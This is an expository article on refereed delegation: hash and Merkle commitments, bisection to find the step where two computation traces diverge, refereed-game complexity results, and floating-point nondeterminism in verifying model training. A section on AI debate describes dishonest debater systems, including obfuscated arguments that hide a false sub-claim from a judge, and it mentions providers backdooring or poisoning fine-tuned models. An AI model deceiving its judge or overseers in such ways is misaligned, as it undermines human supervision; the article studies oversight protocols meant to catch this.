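# Refereed delegation and bisection protocols: finding the step where two computations diverge

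## Two answers to one long computation: the problem and its basic terms

Refereed delegation is a way to settle which of several parties ran a computation correctly when the person who needs the answer cannot run it. If the parties disagree, a trusted referee with little computing power makes them narrow the disagreement to a piece of work small enough for the referee to do. The idea comes from complexity theory. Several blockchain projects have built on it, and researchers have since applied it to training and using neural networks.

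Suppose a company wants to fine-tune a language model, which means continuing the training of an existing model on its own data. It lacks suitable machines, so it sends the same program, starting weights, data and random seed to two cloud firms. Each firm returns a file of trained weights, but the two files differ, and the company can't tell from the files which one to trust. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), which describes a dispute system for machine learning, notes that a client might suspect a lazy firm of stopping training early, or a malicious one of poisoning the data or planting a backdoor. The cause could also be innocent, and Walfish and Blumberg's *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* mentions misconfigured machines, hardware faults and data corrupted in storage or in transit. The company could settle the matter by doing the training itself, but it hired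 the firms because it doesn't have the machines to do that.

### States, steps and the divergent step

Describing the dispute precisely requires dividing the computation into steps. In *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, a paper on blockchain disputes, Nehab and Teixeira (2022) write $S$ for the entire state of a machine, which consists of its memory, drives and register contents. A fixed rule, STEP, turns each state into the next, so that $S_{i+1} = \text{STEP}(S_i)$. The machine is deterministic, meaning that a given state always has the same successor, so the starting state $S_0$ determines every later state. The full sequence $S_0, S_1, \dots, S_t$ is the trace of the computation.

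A protocol's designers choose how much work counts as one step. Nehab and Teixeira use a single processor instruction. Arun and colleagues use a whole training step, and their state consists of the model's weights and the running statistics of its optimizer (the routine that adjusts the weights).

Now suppose two parties claim the traces $S_0, \dots, S_t$ and $S'_0, \dots, S'_t$, with $S_0 = S'_0$ and $S_t \neq S'_t$.

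1. Let $j$ be the smallest index at which $S_j \neq S'_j$. There is one, because $t$ qualifies.
2. Since $S_0 = S'_0$, $j$ is at least 1, and by the choice of $j$ the parties agree one place earlier: $S_{j-1} = S'_{j-1}$.
3. So they agree on the state before step $j$ and disagree on the state after it.

Such a step is a divergent step. STEP allows only one successor to $S_{j-1}$, so one or both parties have the wrong state, and anyone who can carry out a single step can find out who is wrong.

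A toy computation shows why it has to be this step and not another place where the traces differ. The state is a number below 100, and each step doubles it, adds one and keeps the last two digits.

| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 | 27 | 55 | 11 | 23 |
| Firm B | 7 | 15 | 31 | 62 | 25 | 51 | 3 | 7 |

Firm B made one error, in going from 31 to 62, and applied the rule correctly at every later step. That error made five of its eight states wrong. A judge who checked only B's last step would find it correct, since twice 3 plus 1 is 7, because only step 3 breaks the rule.

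The judge can read both rows when there are only eight small numbers, but real traces can be far larger. A model with eight billion parameters takes 32 gigabytes in the 32-bit number format, and Adam, a common optimizer, stores another 64 gigabytes, so one state takes about 96 gigabytes. A trace of ten thousand training steps would take nearly a petabyte. The parties need a way to refer to states, and to be held to their claims about them, without sending the states themselves.

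### Hashes and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 32 bytes. A hash function is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible inputs than outputs, but no known method can find one in practice. The hash of a state is therefore a commitment, meaning that a party that has sent it cannot later produce a different state with the same hash. Two parties can also check whether their 96-gigabyte states are identical by comparing 32-byte hashes.

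A plain hash has one awkward property: to check anything about the data behind it, one needs all the data. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, removes the difficulty. Cut the state into eight words, $w_0$ to $w_7$, and hash each of them. Then join neighbouring hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until one hash is left:

```
                    root
             /               \
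         h0123               h4567
        /     \             /     \
      h01     h23         h45     h67
     /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
    h0  h1  h2  h3      h4  h5  h6  h7
```

The root commits to all eight words at once. When the tree covers a whole machine state, its root is the state hash.

Suppose the referee holds only the root, and a party wants to prove that word 5 has a certain value. It sends the value and three hashes: $h_4$, $h_{67}$ and $h_{0123}$. The referee hashes the claimed value to get $h_5$, and then computes

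- $h_{45}$ from $h_4$ and $h_5$,
- $h_{4567}$ from $h_{45}$ and $h_{67}$,
- the root from $h_{0123}$ and $h_{4567}$.

The three hashes form a membership proof. They are the siblings of the nodes on the path from the leaf to the root. The leaf's position determines the side on which each sibling goes, so the proof fixes the word's position as well as its value. The referee hashes the leaf with each sibling in turn and accepts the claim if the result matches the root it already holds.

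To pass off a false value, a party would need a chain of hashes that starts from a different word than the true chain but ends in the same root. Somewhere along the way, two different inputs would have to give the same output, and nobody can find such a collision.

Doubling the number of words adds only one hash to the proof, so a state of about a billion words needs thirty hashes, or 960 bytes. Nehab and Teixeira also use the sibling hashes for updates. If word 5 changes, the same three hashes let the referee compute the new root without seeing the other seven words.

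### Rerun it, take a vote, or demand a proof

A trusted party could check the result by running the whole program again, but Arun and colleagues point out that a trusted party with enough capacity could have done the job at the start. Auditing a small sample of results takes less computation, but Walfish and Blumberg observe that it works only if wrong results are fairly frequent. It will probably miss a single corrupted run among thousands. Trusted hardware, which attests to the code it ran, is faster than either method but requires trusting the maker of the chip.

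The traditional engineering solution is voting. The company hires a third firm and accepts whatever result two of the three report. This requires three runs instead of one and assumes that at least two firms are honest and competent. It also assumes that failures are independent, which Walfish and Blumberg doubt because cloud providers tend to run the same hardware and software. If each firm errs independently 1% of the time, two or more of the three err together in about 0.03% of cases. If the errors come from a faulty library that all three use, the figure rises to 1%, the same as for a single firm. An adversary who controls two of the firms can make the company accept any result.

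In *Refereed delegation of computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) showed that a client can rely on a much weaker assumption, that at least one of the hired servers is honest. Under that assumption, their method guarantees the right answer by using collision-resistant hashing and finding the step where the servers' computations diverge.

A validity proof is data that a firm sends with its output to convince a checker that the output is right, without needing a second party. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) states three main properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can always produce a proof that passes. Soundness means that a prover with limited computing power has only a negligible chance of passing a proof of a false statement. Succinctness means that the proof and the work of checking it grow more slowly than the computation does. Many such proofs also hide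 the model's weights from the checker, a property called zero knowledge. Roughly, the prover writes the computation as a large set of equations, commits to every intermediate value, and encodes the record so that a false entry anywhere shows up, with high probability, at a few places chosen at random. The checker has to trust the mathematics and the description of the program, but not anyone's honesty.

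The extra work falls on the prover, and it has been shrinking so quickly that older figures are misleading. *The path to secure and efficient zkVMs*, from the venture firm a16z crypto, put the work of proving an ordinary program at close to a million times that of running it. (A zkVM is a virtual machine that produces a proof of whatever software it runs.) In early 2025, Arun and colleagues put the factor at at least ten thousand with the best techniques. Solberg's *Sable* (2026), a preprint from the company MoonMath.ai, reports that for a language model with 32 billion parameters, on one graphics processor, a proof takes between 41 and 50 times as long as computing the same text. A proof covering 4,096 tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, took 92.5 seconds.

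That figure is for inference, the use of a finished model, but the company in the example needs to know how long it takes to prove training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports two to four minutes to prove a single step of low-rank fine-tuning, about a thousand times as long as running the step. This kind of training needs relatively little computation because it changes only a small add-on to the weights. At that rate, ten thousand steps would take well under an hour to run and two to four weeks to prove. Liang and colleagues consider proving every step of a large model's training impractical with current techniques, so they prove how well the finished model scores on data that an auditor picks after the weights are fixed.

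Sable's proof also does not cover the model people actually use, but a slightly different one. Solberg replaces the original with a version that calculates only in whole numbers, and this version picks the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard test text. On two benchmarks of knowledge and arithmetic, the substitutes for two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals, so the difference may not matter much in practice.

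Having two firms run the program and occasionally resolve a dispute over the result takes, in theory, a little more computation than two runs. Arun and colleagues put the total for their own system at less than ten runs, far less than any validity proof of training requires. The saving depends on at least one firm being honest and on a step rule that allows only one result.

### Rounding, and why the order of additions matters

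Sable uses whole numbers because computers do not calculate exactly with fractions or with very large ranges of values. FP32, the 32-bit floating-point format, stores a number as a sign, a power of two and 24 significant binary digits, so it can hold every whole number up to about 16.8 million. Between roughly 67 million and 134 million, the numbers it can store are 8 apart, and the machine rounds any value in between to the nearest one.

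So 100,000,000 has an exact place in FP32, and −99,999,999 does not; it becomes −100,000,000. Add the same three numbers in two different orders:

- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
- 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

Both machines correctly follow IEEE-754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, which fixes how each addition rounds. Floating-point addition is not associative, so moving the brackets can change the sum. The example is extreme because the large numbers cancel and leave only the rounding error. Usually the two sums would differ in the last digit or two.

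Neural networks consist largely of long sums. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum, often of thousands of terms, and a graphics processor splits the terms among many threads and adds up the partial results. Arun and colleagues explain that the order of addition depends on the number of cores, the size of the memory and how the numbers are laid out in it. Two honest firms with different chips can therefore run the same program on the same data and end up with slightly different weights. The difference can grow when a model generates text. Solberg notes that one changed token alters every token after it.

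The three-line proof still shows that two honest traces that end differently contain a divergent step, but that step no longer implies that at least one party is wrong. That inference requires each state to have a single correct successor, and a rule that says only "add these numbers" allows several. Hashing also hides the size of the discrepancy, which could otherwise help distinguish an honest difference from a fabricated one, because a state that differs in one final digit and an invented state both produce hashes that look nothing like the expected one.

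The other remedies have the same problem. Three honest firms using three kinds of chip may return three different files, leaving no majority to follow. Engineers have either forced all honest machines to add numbers in the same order or accepted differences below some limit, and both approaches sacrifice some speed or certainty. Without one of them, a referee who reruns the divergent step will add the numbers in the order its own machine uses, and decide for the firm that happened to use the same order.

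## Refereed games: what two opposed provers can show a weak judge

Rounding doesn't arise in the theory behind refereed delegation, because its machines work on exact symbols and every state has one successor. Complexity theorists wanted to know how much a judge with limited time can learn from two powerful claimants, called provers, who contradict each other. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, trace the idea to work that Feige and co-authors published in 1988, and theorists had most of the answers by 1997.

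### One prover, a team, or two opponents

An example of a yes-or-no question about an input $x$ of $n$ symbols is whether a certain program, started on $x$, ends by printing "yes". An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$.

Gutoski (2005), in *Short Quantum Games*, defines a refereed game with three participants. The referee runs in polynomial time and may toss coins. The yes-prover tries to make the referee accept $x$, the no-prover tries to make the referee reject it, and neither has any limit on computing power. The referee questions them both, may base later questions on earlier answers, and finally accepts or rejects. Since the referee has only polynomial time, the whole conversation has polynomial length. The game decides the question if it meets two conditions:

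- **Completeness.** If the true answer is yes, the yes-prover has a strategy that makes the referee accept with probability at least $1-c$, whatever the no-prover does.
- **Soundness.** If the true answer is no, the no-prover has a strategy that makes the referee reject with probability at least $1-s$, whatever the yes-prover does.

The error probabilities $c$ and $s$ need not be small, because the referee can repeat the game and take the majority verdict. If each run gives the right verdict two times in three, the majority of 101 runs is wrong less than 0.4% of the time.

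An interactive proof has only one prover. Its completeness condition is the same except that there is no opponent, but its soundness condition is stricter. Without an opponent's help, the referee must ensure that no prover strategy can convince it of a false claim with probability above $s$. In a refereed game, the referee can rely on an honest opponent to help expose a false claim.

A multi-prover proof has several provers on the same side. They may agree on a strategy beforehand, but they cannot communicate once the questions start, and the referee looks for contradictions between their answers. If the claim is false, all of them may be lying, so the method depends on preventing them from communicating, which would be hard to guarantee with two cloud firms.

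### Which problems each arrangement can decide

Theorists measure the power of these arrangements by the problems they let a polynomial-time referee decide. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, however long that takes. EXP allows exponential time, up to $2^{n^k}$ steps for some constant $k$, and therefore exponential memory. NEXP contains the problems whose yes answers have a proof that a machine can check in exponential time. Each class contains the one before it. Most researchers believe that all three differ, but nobody has proved it.

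| Who talks to the referee | Problems the referee can decide |
|---|---|
| One prover | PSPACE |
| Several cooperating provers, kept apart | NEXP |
| Two opposed provers who see every message | PSPACE |
| Two opposed provers with private channels, one question and one answer each | PSPACE |
| Two opposed provers with private channels, polynomially many rounds | EXP |

In 1990, Shamir completed the proof of the first line, usually written IP = PSPACE, using a technique by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. The result for public messages is older. Chandra and Stockmeyer showed that PSPACE is exactly what a referee can decide by watching two players in a game of perfect information, where each sees all the other's moves.

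*Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) illustrates this with logical formulas. Suppose the claim is that for some $x$, for every $y$, there is a $z$ such that "($x$ or $y$) and ($z$ or not $y$)" is true. The yes-prover picks $x$, the no-prover picks $y$, the yes-prover picks $z$, and the referee puts the three values into the formula. The claim is true, and the yes-prover can always win by setting $x$ and $z$ to true. With three hundred variables, the referee could never try all the combinations, but the game still takes only three hundred moves.

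In these public games, a real opponent does not enlarge the class of problems the referee can decide. Feigenbaum's survey describes variants in which the no-prover only tosses coins, and the class is still PSPACE. With a real opponent, though, the referee needs no coins.

Private channels give the larger class in the last line of the table. Koller and Megiddo showed in 1992 that no refereed game can decide a problem outside EXP. Their algorithm solves two-player games in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, which contains every way the game could go. For a refereed game, that tree is at most exponentially large. Feige and Kilian proved in 1997 that refereed games can decide every problem in EXP, so RG = EXP.

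Feige and Kilian also proved that with a single round, in which the referee asks each prover one question and gets one answer, the class is PSPACE. With only one prover, one round cannot cover PSPACE unless many complexity classes turn out to be equal, which few researchers expect (Gutoski, 2010, *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*). If the provers each send one message and the referee asks nothing, the class appears to shrink much further. Ghosh and Watrous (2020) identify it as $S_2^p$ in *Complexity limitations on one-turn quantum refereed games*. A randomized polynomial-time machine could solve every problem in $S_2^p$ if it could also consult a solver for NP, the class of problems whose yes answers have short proofs.

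Ghosh and Watrous count turns, and a round is two turns. Some older papers use the same notation to count rounds, so RG(1) can mean either $S_2^p$ or PSPACE. For any fixed number of turns that is three or more, the class lies between PSPACE and EXP, but nobody has published an exact characterization. Gutoski called the question open in 2010, and it appears to still be open.

### Questioning two provers about an exponentially long run

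Suppose a machine runs for $2^{100}$ steps but uses little memory, so that one of its states fits in a message. The yes-prover claims that the run leads from state $S$ to state $S'$. The referee asks for the halfway state, after $2^{99}$ steps. If the original claim is false, at least one of the two halves is false, whatever halfway state the yes-prover names. An honest no-prover, who knows the true run, points to a false half, and the referee asks for that half's midpoint. After a hundred rounds, one step is left, and the referee checks it. If the yes-prover told the truth throughout, every half is true, so the last step passes the check.

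This works with public messages and without coin tosses. It covers PSPACE, where computations may be very long but states are small. In EXP a state can fill exponentially many memory cells, so the yes-prover cannot send it. The referee could ask about single cells and check each against the few cells that determined it one step earlier, but going back one step at a time takes exponentially many rounds. Halving fails because one cell of the final state may depend on every cell of the middle state.

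No public protocol of polynomial length can get around this unless PSPACE equals EXP, because a machine with polynomial memory can work out who wins a public game by exploring the tree one branch at a time and remembering only the current branch. With private channels, a prover must choose the same reply in all situations it cannot tell apart, so the branches are no longer independent. Branch-by-branch search then fails, and Koller and Megiddo's algorithm works on the whole tree instead.

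Feige and Kilian's proof uses a variant of arithmetization, the technique behind IP = PSPACE, which turns statements about computations into statements about polynomials. A simplified picture shows how arithmetization relates to secrecy.

1. Treat a state of $2^{100}$ cells as a polynomial in 100 variables, one for each bit of a cell's address, and calculate modulo a large prime $p$. Two states that differ in even one cell give polynomials that agree on at most a fraction $100/p$ of all points. If $p$ exceeds $10^{18}$, that is less than one point in $10^{16}$.
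2. The referee can therefore compare the provers' versions of a gigantic state by asking each of them for one number, the polynomial's value at a random point.
3. Halving now finds two neighbouring states such that the provers agree on the earlier one and disagree on the later one. To check the step between them, the referee needs values of the earlier polynomial at other points, and a lying prover can invent these.
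4. The invented values have to fit a polynomial. A liar who knows at which point the referee questioned the opponent can construct a false polynomial that gives the right value there. A liar who doesn't know the point will almost certainly miss it.

Turning this into a complete protocol, in which the referee also learns which prover's answer is false, takes much more algebra. Secrecy is easier to arrange than in a multi-prover proof, because an honest prover has no reason to pass its questions to a lying opponent. Encrypted channels are therefore enough.

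A hash commitment would work in public, but a prover with unlimited computing power can find two states with the same hash. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum could rely on hashing because they assumed the servers had ordinary computing power.

### Ordinary provers and a weaker referee

RG = EXP is of little use to the company that wants a fine-tuned model. Training takes polynomial time, so a polynomial-time referee could do it without any provers. The definition also allows the honest prover unlimited power, and for the hardest problems in EXP it needs exponential time. A practical protocol must require little more of an honest party than running the program, and far less of the referee.

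Theorists have weakened the referee in various ways, without always reducing the players' work. Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor showed that a referee can decide all of PSPACE by tossing $O(\log n)$ coins and reading a constant number of bits of the players' exchange. This works because the players write their moves in a highly redundant code, but they still have unlimited computing power.

*Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (2026) describes a referee that uses a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of coin tosses, whatever the length of the input. With public messages, it can judge a dispute over any problem in P, the class of polynomial-time problems. The provers report what the simulated machine reads from the input, and the referee follows one of that machine's reading heads to catch false reports. Because it follows the simulated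 computation from beginning to end unless it finds a false report, such a referee would save the company memory but hardly any time.

### A learner who compares two opaque models

Canetti and colleagues use two opposed provers, one of them honest, to help a learner decide which of two models predicts better, a question that cannot be settled by rerunning a program. In their example, the models predict how proteins interact, and checking one prediction may mean making the proteins in a laboratory and imaging them. The learner can see each model's outputs but not how it works. Testing both models on a random sample fails when they nearly always agree, because the sample may contain no input on which they differ. The provers therefore supply random inputs on which the models disagree, and the learner picks the model with fewer errors on them.

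To make sure the provers draw these inputs fairly, the learner needs sums over all $2^d$ possible inputs, where $d$ is the number of bits in an input. One prover states the total and the totals for the two halves of the domain. If the total is false, at least one half-total is false, and the opponent names it. They repeat this on the named half until, after $d$ rounds, one input is left, and the learner checks its value directly. For right-or-wrong errors on uniformly distributed inputs, the chosen model's error rate is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times that of the better model, except with a small probability. The learner checks the ground truth only once, whereas with a single prover it would have to check it for almost every possible input.

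In general, the provers need time exponential in $d$, and Canetti and colleagues show that this is unavoidable if certain standard problems are as hard as most researchers think. They found efficient provers for a special case in which each model depends on only a few known bits of the input. Their learner is as weak as a practical referee should be, but they usually still assume an honest prover with unlimited computing power, as the older theory did.

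### Debate between AI systems

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too complex for a person to check. Two systems defend opposing answers and a human judges the exchange. With unlimited debaters and a polynomial-time judge, the class of problems that debate can decide is PSPACE, as for other games with public messages. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why researchers wanted a second system when a single prover reaches the same class. Judging a legal contract involves human judgment, which theorists would call an oracle because someone can consult it but nobody can write it out as a formula. The proof that IP = PSPACE fails when the computation consults an arbitrary oracle. The corresponding proof for debate still works, because an opponent can narrow the dispute to one question that the judge can answer.

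Debaters in practice have limited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses this with a protocol in which honest debaters simulate a machine of $T$ steps that may consult human judgment, and the judge reads a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of $T$. The protocol needs an agreed machine, but for an open question a debater has to propose its own way of splitting the question into sub-claims. In 2020, Barnes described a problem with this, which she called obfuscated arguments: a dishonest debater can split an easy question into hard sub-claims, and the opponent may know that one of them is false without being able to find it.

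In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the opponent estimates the probability of each sub-claim instead of finding the false one, and the debater who proposed the sub-claims picks one estimate to dispute. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, and only for arguments that tolerate small errors in their parts. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol in which honesty is each debater's best policy on every question, not just on average. Suppose Alice says that a claim is true if most papers in a field support it, and that two thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks at random among the papers she counted as support, and catches a false one with probability at least $\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}$. If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the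 claim, one error would overturn it, so Bob can point this out and win at once.

Bob's chance of catching a lie falls with every level of the argument. With a 1 in 4 chance at each level, he catches a lie in an argument five levels deep about once in 1,024 debates, so he needs roughly 3,000 debates to be 95% sure of catching it. Reading every sub-claim would be far worse, since splitting each claim into 99 leaves about 9.5 billion at the bottom. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only access to human judgment is through queries.

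Debate assumes that the two systems are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. Chen and colleagues doubt that these assumptions are realistic. They built single-prover proofs for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. Other researchers have shown that such proofs cannot exist for all computations that consult an oracle.

Refereed delegation easily handles arguments in which every step must be right. All the methods that allow for errors in the parts exclude such arguments. If a result depended on ten thousand steps, Bob would win under those methods by objecting that the argument is too sensitive. A training run has this form, but two firms can still settle a dispute about one, because the honest firm has applied the agreed rule at every step and can find the false step by comparing its own states with the other firm's.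 Debaters who have no agreed rule for a step cannot make that comparison.

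## The two-party bisection protocol, step by step

In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) turned the comparison of two parties' states into a protocol that requires only ordinary computers and a collision-resistant hash function. The protocol, which they called refereed delegation of computation, needs only one honest server.

The client does not need to know which server is honest, and one server can win against nine that agree on a different answer. *VerSum* (van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2014) explains why it is reasonable to assume that one server is honest. Nobody hires a firm they believe to be dishonest, so the main worry is that someone has broken into a server or put pressure on its operator. Hiring several independent firms protects the client if this happens to one of them.

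In what follows there are two servers, parties A and B, and the client acts as referee.

### Commit, search, check

The referee starts with $M_0$, the hash of the starting state, which contains the program and its input. It also sets a limit of $t$ steps. If the program finishes early, the machine stays in its final state for the remaining steps, so both traces have the same length. The protocol steps below use the notation of Nehab and Teixeira.

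1. Each party runs the program and sends the referee the hash of its final state. If the two hashes match, the referee accepts the result and there is nothing more to do.
2. If they differ, the referee marks two positions in the trace, $u = 0$ and $v = t$.
3. The referee asks both parties for their state hash at the midpoint $m$, which is $(u+v)/2$ rounded down. If the answers match, it moves $u$ to $m$. If they differ, it moves $v$ to $m$.
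4. It repeats this until $v = u + 1$. It now has a hash $N$ for the state before step $v$, which both parties gave, and two different hashes, $I_A$ and $I_B$, for the state after it.
5. It asks A for a short record of what the machine read and wrote during that step, and uses the record to compute the next state hash itself. If the result is $I_A$, A wins. Otherwise B wins.

The winner then sends the output words, with Merkle proofs that they are part of the final state whose hash it committed to at the beginning.

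Suppose a run has 16 steps, and the parties' states are the same up to state 10 and different from state 11 on.

| Question | Hashes at that state | Stretch still in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 to 16 |
| State 8 | match | 8 to 16 |
| State 12 | differ | 8 to 12 |
| State 10 | match | 10 to 12 |
| State 11 | differ | 10 to 11 |

Four questions isolate step 11, the one that leads from state 10 to state 11.

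### Carrying out one step without the state

The referee can check step 11 with only a 32-byte hash of state 10 because a single processor instruction uses very few words of memory. The access log that A sends lists those words in order. Each entry gives the type of access (read or write), the address, the value stored there before the access, and the sibling hashes that prove this value.

Take an instruction that adds 5 to the number in register 7. If the machine's registers are themselves words of the state, the step takes five accesses:

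| Access | Word | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | program counter | 400 | |
| Read | word 400 | "add 5 to register 7" | |
| Read | register 7 | 120 | |
| Write | register 7 | 120 | 125 |
| Write | program counter | 400 | 401 |

The referee uses its own copy of the machine's rule to determine each access from the values read so far. It rejects A's log if the log has a different address or a write where the rule requires a read. For a read, the referee checks the membership proof against the current state hash. For a write, it first checks the old value in the same way, then computes the new state hash from the same siblings. It checks the next access against this new hash.

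The old value must be checked even though the machine is about to overwrite it, because this check is the only evidence that the siblings are genuine. Without it, A could take the siblings from its own false state, and the new hash would match the false one A had claimed. The check ensures that the hash after the fifth access is the hash of the only state that can follow state 10.

### Why an honest party wins

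Throughout the search, the parties agree on the hash at $u$ and disagree on the hash at $v$. This is true at the start because both accept $M_0$ and their final hashes differ. It stays true because $u$ moves only to a position where the hashes match and $v$ only to one where they differ. Each question halves the distance between $u$ and $v$, so after $\log_2 t$ questions the distance is 1 and the search has found a divergent step.

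Suppose A is honest. Every hash it sent was correct, so $N$ is the hash of the true state before the disputed step and $I_A$ is the hash of the true state after it. A has a genuine access log for the step, from which the referee calculates $I_A$, so A wins.

Now suppose B is honest. B also gave $N$, so $N$ is again the true hash. The true next hash is $I_B$, and $I_A$ differs from it. To win, A needs a log that leads from $N$ to $I_A$. Since the referee applies the correct rule, that log would have to contain a false value or sibling that still hashes to the right root, which requires a collision. A therefore fails, and B wins without sending a log.

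The proof holds even if the parties answer openly and in turn. A liar who sees each of the honest party's hashes before replying can choose the step at which it loses by copying some hashes and contradicting others. It still loses, because it has already committed to a false final hash.

The referee checks only one step of the computation, which may be far from the end, and never checks the final answer. It accepts the winner's answer because the loser made a false claim and at least one party is honest, so the winner must be honest and its final state correct.

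### A trillion steps in seven kilobytes

As an example, a run might take $2^{40}$ steps, about 1.1 trillion, on a machine with $2^{30}$ words of memory, or eight gigabytes. The software processor that Nehab and Teixeira tested executed 10.2 billion instructions in 109 seconds. At that speed, this run would take a little over three hours.

The search takes 40 rounds. Each party sends a 32-byte hash per round, for a total of 2,560 bytes, and the two final hashes add 64 bytes. Each entry of the access log contains thirty sibling hashes (960 bytes) and about 17 bytes for the type, address and value, so five entries take just under 5 kilobytes. The referee therefore receives about 7.5 kilobytes in total. To check the log, it computes 31 hashes for each read and 62 for each write, or 217 for the addition above. Doubling the length of the run adds one round and 64 bytes.

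In general, let $k$ stand for the size of a hash, which is also a measure of the work of computing one, and let $s$ be the number of words of memory. The referee handles two hashes in each of $\log t$ rounds and a fixed number of log entries with $\log s$ hashes each. Its total effort is

$$O(k \log t + k \log s).$$

A party's work takes more care to estimate. It first runs the program, which takes $t$ steps. In the search it must produce the state at each midpoint, and if it went back to the beginning every time, the reruns could add up to $t \log t$ steps. It can instead keep a copy of the state at $u$ and start from there. The first midpoint then costs $t/2$ steps, the next $t/4$, and so on, which adds up to less than $t$. A dispute therefore costs a party at most one more run, plus the copying and hashing of a state in every round. Hashing a state takes effort $ks$, which gives

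$$O(t + ks \log t).$$

The second term can be large. Building a Merkle tree over a billion words requires about two billion hashes, so building forty requires about 86 billion, which could well take longer than the run itself. A party can avoid most of this hashing by updating its tree instead of building a new one. After about ten rounds, the stretch it has to rerun has fewer steps than the memory has words, so most of the words stay the same.

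### Fewer rounds, or no search at all

Halving is only one way to divide the disputed stretch. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, describe the TrueBit system, in which one party, the Solver, posts the hashes of $c$ equally spaced states in each round. The other party, the Challenger, replies with the number of the first one that differs from her own. That takes $\log t / \log c$ rounds. For $2^{40}$ steps and 32-byte hashes, the trade-off looks like this:

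| States per round | Rounds | Hashes posted, in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 2,560 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,560 |
| 16 | 10 | 5,120 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 131,072 |

Posting four states per round instead of two cuts the number of rounds in half without increasing the total data. Posting more than four reduces the rounds further but increases the total data. When every message has to wait for a new blockchain block, designers will usually accept more data in return for fewer rounds.

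When a computation has a simple structure, the parties may not need to search. Teutsch and Reitwießner give the example of multiplying two matrices. Suppose the Solver claims that one entry of the product, the sum of 2×4, 3×1 and 1×5, is 17. The Challenger posts the running totals 0, 8, 11 and 16. The judges check only that the first is 0 and the last is not 17. The Solver must then point to a false addition, and he loses because there is none. If the Challenger had objected to a correct entry, at least one of her additions would be false, and the Solver could name it. Multiplying two matrices with a thousand rows and columns takes a billion multiplications. To settle a dispute over one entry, the Challenger posts 1,001 numbers and the judges check one multiplication and one addition.

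### Traces that part, rejoin and part again

Bisection is guaranteed to find the first step at which two computations differ only if their traces stay different after they first diverge, and they may not. In the toy computation from the first section, each step doubles the state, adds one and keeps the last two digits. If a party writes 13 instead of 63, the error disappears one step later, because both numbers lead to 27. In a real machine, an error also disappears if it affects a word that the program overwrites before reading it.

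Suppose two 16-step traces differ at states 3 to 5, agree from 6 to 10, and differ again from 11 on. Bisection compares states 8, 12, 10 and 11, as before, and finds step 11 but not step 3. If the first difference had lasted until state 9, the traces would have differed at state 8, so bisection would have compared states 8, 4, 2 and 3 and found step 3, even though the final results differ because of step 11. The proof needs only some divergent step, so an honest party wins in either case.

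The search can also end at a different step from the one where the fault occurred. Suppose a memory error corrupts B's original run at step 11, and B reruns the program without error to answer the referee's questions. B's hashes now match A's at states 8, 12, 14 and 15, and only the false final hash from the original run differs. The search ends at step 16, where nothing went wrong in either run.

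Van den Hooff and colleagues built a system that avoids the problem of rejoining traces by comparing histories instead of states. A server answers each question with a hash of the entire history up to that point. Once two histories differ, they differ at every later point, so the search finds the first difference.

The system also uses function calls as its steps. It records each call and the value it returns, and the referee checks one function instead of one instruction. In one of the designers' examples, G(5) calls H(10), doubles the result and returns it. If two servers agree that H(10) returned 11 but give 22 and 23 for G(5), the client runs G itself, takes the 11 from the agreed history, and gets 22 without running H. The designers chose function calls because they wanted to process growing logs such as the Bitcoin blockchain, where a server can reuse the recorded history of old calls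 when a new entry arrives.

Keeping all this ready makes disputes quick but takes a lot of storage. For a computation over 14 gigabytes of Bitcoin blocks, a server built about 365 gigabytes of data structures.

### When both parties are wrong

Both parties may be wrong at the divergent step. Suppose the toy computation is at state 31 and the correct next value is 63, but A claims 62 and B claims 64. In Nehab and Teixeira's version, the referee examines only A's log, so A fails and B wins with a false claim.

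In van den Hooff and colleagues' protocol, the client compares the correct successor with both claims, so it can conclude that both servers are wrong. This takes almost no extra work, because a valid log from either party gives the referee the correct hash. It helps only if both parties err at the step the search finds. If B's error lies elsewhere, B passes the check and the referee accepts its wrong answer.

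A party with the right final answer can lose to one with a wrong answer. Suppose a bad memory cell makes A's states 3 to 9 wrong, step 10 overwrites the cell, and A's remaining states are all correct. B's states are correct through state 10 and wrong from state 11 on. The search compares states 8, 4, 2 and 3 and ends at step 3, where A is at fault, so the referee rejects A and accepts B's false result. The protocol's guarantee still holds, because it applies only when at least one party has every state right, and here neither does.

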